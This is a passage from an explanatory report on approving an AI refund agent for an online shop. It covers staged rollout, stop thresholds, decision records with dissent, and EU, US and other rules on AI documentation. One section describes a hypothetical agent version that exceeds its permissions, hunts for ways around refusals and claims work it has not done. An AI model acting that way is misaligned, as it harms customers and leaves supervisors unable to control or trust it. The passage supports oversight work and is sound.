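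The record should include dissent to show what the manager knew when she made the decision. Brömme would record the participants, their arguments, dissenting views and the remaining uncertainty. If a colleague warned about customers with the same name and the manager approved anyway, an auditor should be able to find the warning and her answer. People may be reluctant to object to their manager in writing, so the form should ask for the strongest objection even when everyone agrees.

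Because the approval has an expiry date, someone must review it again even if nothing else prompts them to. Refund requests change with the seasons and the product range, so evidence from March mail is weaker by December even if the agent stays the same.

### Rejecting a more capable version

Suppose the vendor later offers a version C, which persists longer with difficult cases than version B and finishes more of them without help. But in the shop's tests, it does not reliably stay within its permissions, and it sometimes claims to have done work it has not done.

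These failures make persistence more dangerous. Persistence helps an agent finish more work, but it also leads an agent that ignores its limits to keep looking for ways around a refusal. If the agent's reports are also unreliable, its supervisors may not find out. The manager should therefore reject version C, no matter how many more cases it finishes.

A rejection needs the same quality of evidence as an approval. The file should include the test cases, the number of runs, the thresholds and version B's results, so an auditor can recheck the decision and the manager can tell the vendor which kinds of failure to fix.

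### Releasing the agent in stages

The manager does not have to choose between no customers and all of them. She can approve one stage at a time:

| Stage | What the agent does | Cases a day | Most it could pay in a day without approval, at one refund a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Works on copies of new messages, with a test payment account | 2,000 | Nothing |
| Supervised | Drafts replies and refunds, and staff check and send each one | 200 | Nothing |
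| Limited | Acts alone on a random 5% of cases | 100 | 20,000 euros |
| Full | Acts alone on all cases within its limits | 2,000 | 400,000 euros |

Staff have to choose the cases for the limited stage at random. If they give the agent the easy cases first, they won't learn much about the rest from good results.

A small stage limits the damage but produces little evidence about rare failures. Four weeks at 100 cases a day gives 2,800 cases. At the register's estimate of 1 disclosure in 2,000, the shop would expect one or two disclosures, which is too few to measure the rate well. A month without disclosures should therefore not count as proof that the agent is ready for full use.

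The stop conditions need new thresholds at each stage. The full deployment stops after two disclosures within an hour, but in the limited stage the agent handles only about four cases an hour, so half its replies in an hour would have to be wrong before it stopped. One disclosure in a day would be a better threshold. The payment cap of 5,000 euros an hour would also be too high, at 40 times the normal payout of about 125 euros.

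### Whether software may approve alone

Programs can already compare digests, recompute scores and apply vetoes. One argument for letting them give the approval too is that they are quick and apply the same rule every time, while an agent's vendor may release updates faster than any manager can read an evidence package.

The main objection is that a program checks only what people have declared. If the system card omits the voucher tool, every comparison can still succeed. A judge model could look for such omissions, but Brömme warns that a faulty or manipulated auditing agent can still produce a correctly formatted and signed finding. He recommends giving any auditing agent separate keys and an independent source of records, and having people regularly check a sample of its findings. Even in his model of an organisation made up of agents, with a "CEO agent" at the top, final acceptance of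 risk stays with a human or a legal entity.

A human signature can also be an empty formality if the manager signs whenever the program shows "ready" without using her own judgement. The shop could require her to read the 14 wrong decisions and write a sentence about the worst one before she signs.

The shop can divide decisions between software and people by how much harm a mistake would do. Software may block a release, stop the agent or move it back a stage on its own, since the usual harm from a wrong stop is some delay. It may also approve changes that need no new test, such as a replacement payment key with identical rights. A person has to approve a first launch, a move to a later stage, or any increase in the agent's powers.

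### The refund agent's decision record

The evaluators have now settled one of the three unknown runs, because the payment service's records showed a single correct refund. The two runs that crashed twice remain unknown. The manager's record reads:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Hold. The agent may not write to customers or pay refunds |
| Requested use | 2,000 refund cases a day, with up to 200 euros on each order without approval |
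| Version | Version B, with the digest of its manifest |
| Evidence | All seven documents, the result of the recomputation and the outside reviewer's report |
| Reasons | Refund decisions pass, but all three vetoes are inconclusive because of the two unknown runs. Nobody has tested the reply filter on the shop's own cases |
| Permitted meanwhile | The shadow stage, with a copy of the order database and a test payment account |
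| Needed for a new decision | A new contract and 600 new cases, with at most two unknown runs; direct tests of all three payment and access controls; a filter test that includes customers with the same name |
| Residual risk accepted | None. The estimate of one disclosure a day is still mostly a guess |
| Exceptions | None |
| Dissent | The head of customer service would approve the supervised stage now |
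| Signatory | The operations manager, by name, on 18 March |
| Expiry | 30 April, or earlier if the manifest changes |

The head of customer service has a reasonable argument. The test harness caused both crashes, the new contract will allow two unknown runs anyway, and agreeing on the right answers for 600 new cases will take about 100 hours of staff time. In the supervised stage, staff would also see every reply before a customer did.

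The record also includes the manager's answer. If she decided how many gaps to tolerate after seeing how many there were, she could excuse any gap in any test. Supervision would not fully solve the problem either, because the agent could open a stranger's record before staff saw its draft.

An auditor may still agree with the head of customer service. If the new tests find nothing, the shop will have spent 100 hours on two crashes and might then set a tolerance for harness failures in its next contract, before the first run.

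## What laws and official frameworks require

Laws on AI documentation mostly cover the most powerful models, government agencies, and uses that can seriously affect someone's life, such as hiring. Few would apply to the shop's refund agent, so the shop wrote its own rules for this decision. Data-protection law may require the shop to assess how the agent uses customers' data, but not to prove that the agent pays the right refunds.

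These rules are still worth knowing because the shop might later use an agent for something they cover. They can also help the shop judge which of its seven documents go beyond common practice.

### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes between providers, who put an AI system on the market or into service under their own name, and deployers, who use one in their work. Its strictest duties for AI systems apply to those classed as high-risk. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others have sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which includes selecting job applicants and assessing people's credit but not handling refunds for an online shop.

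The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Those for the listed uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 and postponed those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. According to the regulation, the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready in time.

Other parts of the Act already apply to the shop. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The amended law does not require them to guarantee any individual's level of knowledge. The shop could meet this duty by teaching its refund supervisors which mistakes the agent tends to make. The provider must also make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that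 is obvious. The shop may be the provider if it builds the agent itself.

The Act also bans some practices outright. Since 2 December 2026, the bans have covered systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. A provider can break this rule unintentionally if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

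### What a high-risk file contains

Suppose the vendor also sells an agent that sorts job applications. This use is on the list, so from December 2027 the vendor would need to produce much of what the shop's seven documents contain.

The risk register has the clearest counterpart in law. The European Commission's *Article 9* text requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. The provider should first remove or reduce risks through design, then control the rest, and give deployers the information they need. The remaining risk has to be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The article does not set an acceptable level or specify who in the company makes the judgement. It covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design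 or development, or by providing technical information.

Article 9 also requires part of an evaluation contract. The provider must test the system before it goes on the market, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. A provider that chose a 92% pass mark after testing its hiring agent would not meet this requirement. The article doesn't specify how to count crashes, cheating or unknown results.

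The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what the technical documentation must contain. Much of it would fit in a system card: the intended purpose, the design, the limits of performance, the measures for human oversight, and how the system interacts with other software, including other AI systems. The provider must also record the versions of the system and relevant software, describe changes over the system's lifetime, and explain why its performance metrics are suitable. The file includes the test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the test logs, and all test reports, which the responsible people must date and sign.

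Once the system is in use, it must record events automatically. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) says that providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The paper, whose authors work at the software company JFrog, also notes that the Act does not define a format for recording an agent's session.

Kainan and Hershman propose a signed statement for each piece of work. For a support case, it could link the ticket number to the digest of the agent's log and name the model, the tools and the accountable person. An auditor could then trace a disputed refund to the exact run that produced it. The proposal has the usual limits of signed records. Kainan and Hershman describe the components but report no results from using them.

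The European Commission's *Article 14* text separately requires human oversight. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. They must also be made aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 does not require a threshold for stopping the system or a maximum delay in doing so.

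### Who checks the file, and after which changes

A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the European Commission's *Article 43* page describes an internal check by the provider, without an outside assessor. Some biometric systems need an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. Products follow the assessment procedure in their own safety laws.

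The technical documentation is for national authorities and notified bodies, not the public. A company using the hiring agent would get instructions for use but would have no general right to read the test logs. As with the refund agent, the vendor may therefore have good evidence that the shop can't see.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a change of software architecture as an example and also mentions a change of purpose. Replacing the agent's model could well count, because the main test is whether a change may affect compliance with the Act. Changes to a system that continues to learn are exempt if the provider planned them in advance and described them in the original file. The shop's own rule is easier to apply because it names the changes that need a new decision.

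Older systems may be exempt from most of these duties. If a provider lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin, the duties apply only if its design later changes significantly. Selling one unit before that date extends the exemption to later units of the same type and model. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A vendor could therefore sell an unchanged hiring agent for years without completing the new file, though few agents are likely to stay unchanged that long.

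A deployer can also become a provider by changing what a system is for. If the shop used an ordinary customer-service agent to sort job applications, for example, it would take on the provider's duties. The original vendor would then have to give the shop technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless the vendor had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The shop should check the vendor's terms for such a clause before reusing the agent, because the clause could leave it to produce the whole file without the vendor's help.

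None of these duties is specific to agents. The amending regulation mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes that assessment bodies use to show which technologies they can assess.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter is for the most advanced models, which may pose society-wide risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

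A developer that signs this chapter must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept. It then assesses the model and determines whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must reduce them before releasing the model. The developer explains its decision in a model report to the EU's AI Office, including its reasons for proceeding and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The public may get only a summary of the report.

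This is a go/no-go decision about the model, though the conditions resemble the shop's rules for reopening an approval. A developer could therefore follow the Code fully and still supply a model that pays the shop's refunds twice.

### US federal rules and the NIST framework

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for how federal agencies use and buy AI. TAIRC describes three of its memoranda, including M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" uses. In these uses, AI output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, people's rights or safety. The rules would not apply to an agent that pays refunds for a shop, but they might cover a similar agent that decides tax refunds for the government.

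The agency has to test such a system before deployment and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose, its expected benefit, the suitability of the data and model, the costs, and the effects on privacy and civil rights. It also includes an independent review and a signed acceptance of the risk. This is the closest of the binding rules here to the shop's decision record, because the organisation that uses the system has to justify the use and someone has to accept the risk in writing.

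M-25-22, which covers purchases, tells agencies to test proposed products as far as practicable and to base continuing independent evaluations on data that resembles real use and that the vendor has not seen. If the vendor runs the tests, its results should be detailed enough for others to verify or reproduce where practicable. Under M-26-04, agencies buying language models must obtain an acceptable-use policy, any available model, system or data cards, resources for users, and a way to give feedback. These rules apply to vendors through contracts, and the documents go to the agency and are not automatically made public.

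In April 2026, the US Government Accountability Office reviewed 13 AI purchases at four agencies and found that the agencies were not yet systematically collecting lessons that could improve later purchases. Officials said their policies did not require it. The reuse record that Cuneo and colleagues propose would address this gap.

Private companies can follow NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. It recommends that an organisation document the system's purpose, setting and limits, and later determine whether the system achieves its purpose and whether deployment should proceed. Unlike the older security authorization, it does not specify which official makes this decision or which documents are required. In its companion guide for generative AI, NIST warns that current pre-deployment tests may be inadequate or may not match the setting in which people will use the system.

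NIST has also begun work on agents. In 2025, it proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. In early 2026, it asked the public for information about agent security and started an initiative on agent standards. This work may give the shop better checklists, but it doesn't create a legal duty for private companies.

### State laws and the White House accord

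The main state laws on frontier AI apply to the developers of the most capable models. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois goes further by requiring audits from 2028. None of these laws covers the shop's decision on whether to approve its refund agent, but the shop could learn about the underlying model from the published reports.

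In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, so it does not replace evidence about a particular agent.

### Singapore's framework and ISO/IEC 42001

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary, but it fits the shop better than most of the laws do because it is written for organisations that deploy agents. It advises them to limit an agent's tools, data and independence in advance, and to decide where a person must approve an action. It also advises them to test the agent, introduce it gradually and monitor it. The organisation keeps its own records and does not have to submit them to anyone.

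ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI across an organisation. It requires risk assessments, impact assessments and documented procedures, and an outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets it. Certification is voluntary, though a customer may demand it. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, so a certified vendor could still have an agent that fails the shop's tests.

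### Documents that no instrument clearly demands

The table compares these instruments with the seven documents. "Partly" means an instrument calls for some of a document's contents. The entries are judgements because none of the instruments divides the material into these seven documents.

| | EU AI Act, high-risk | EU Code of Practice | OMB memoranda | NIST framework | California | Singapore | ISO/IEC 42001 |
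|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Yes | Model only | Yes | Yes | Model only | Partly | Partly |
| Version manifest | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Risk register | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Hard constraints and stop conditions | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Evaluation contract | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
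| Test manifest | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Scorecard | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Veto failures reported separately | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Decision before deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |

The laws and frameworks agree most on requiring a description of the system and its risks. Their requirements for showing exactly what the evaluators tested are much weaker. For the version manifest, Annex IV requires software versions but does not mention the agent's instructions, its account permissions, or digests.

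The requirements for a test manifest have a similar gap. Annex IV has the strongest requirement, which covers test logs and all signed reports, and OMB's request for reproducible results has the same aim. But no instrument clearly requires a count of every run the evaluators started, including failed, repeated and excluded runs, with the reason for each exclusion. A provider could file 600 genuine logs without mentioning another 100 runs that went badly.

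No law or official framework clearly requires veto failures to appear separately from the scores. Article 9 comes closest, because it requires the risk from each hazard to be acceptable, as well as the overall risk. If a provider judged the risk of opening strangers' records unacceptable, good refund decisions could not offset it. But the provider decides what is acceptable, and Article 9 sets no rule for presenting the results. The provider could still show version A's average of 95.0 on the first page and report the breach only in an appendix.

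### The cost for smaller organisations

Smaller organisations object that they cannot afford to produce all this evidence. European legislators partly agreed in 2026, writing that the AI Act was more burdensome than expected and that the earlier duty on AI literacy was especially hard on smaller companies.

The refund tests show why the size of the shop matters. Agreeing on the right answers for 600 cases takes 100 hours of staff time, however many customers the shop has. Spread over a year, that is about half a second per case for a shop with 2,000 cases a day. For a shop with 20 cases a day, it is 49 seconds, which could use up much of the time the agent saves.

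Under the amended Act, small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, may submit their technical documentation in a simplified form that the Commission has to provide. This saves writing time but doesn't make the tests cheaper. These companies can also adapt their quality management to their size, provided they keep the rigour needed to comply.

Another answer is to match the evidence to the risk, as *VITAL* does with its tiers. The OMB memorandum requires an impact assessment only for high-impact uses. TAIRC suggests that smaller agencies share testing facilities, run controlled pilots, narrow the use, or require the vendor to support the tests. These agencies should not leave out a whole class of evidence, such as performance in the intended setting.

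The risk depends on whether it is measured per day or per customer. To support a claim of at most one disclosure a day, the large shop needs 5,990 clean runs. The small shop needs only 59, because one disclosure a day is 5% of its cases. But each of its customers could face a risk of 1 in 20, compared with 1 in 2,000 at the large shop. If the law let companies run fewer tests simply because they are small, their customers would have less protection.

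A fairer approach is to require less evidence when the agent can do less harm. The small shop could keep the agent at the supervised stage, with no access to payments or to other customers' records. The shop would still need to know how often staff miss the agent's mistakes, but it would not need to prove that the agent can safely handle payments alone.
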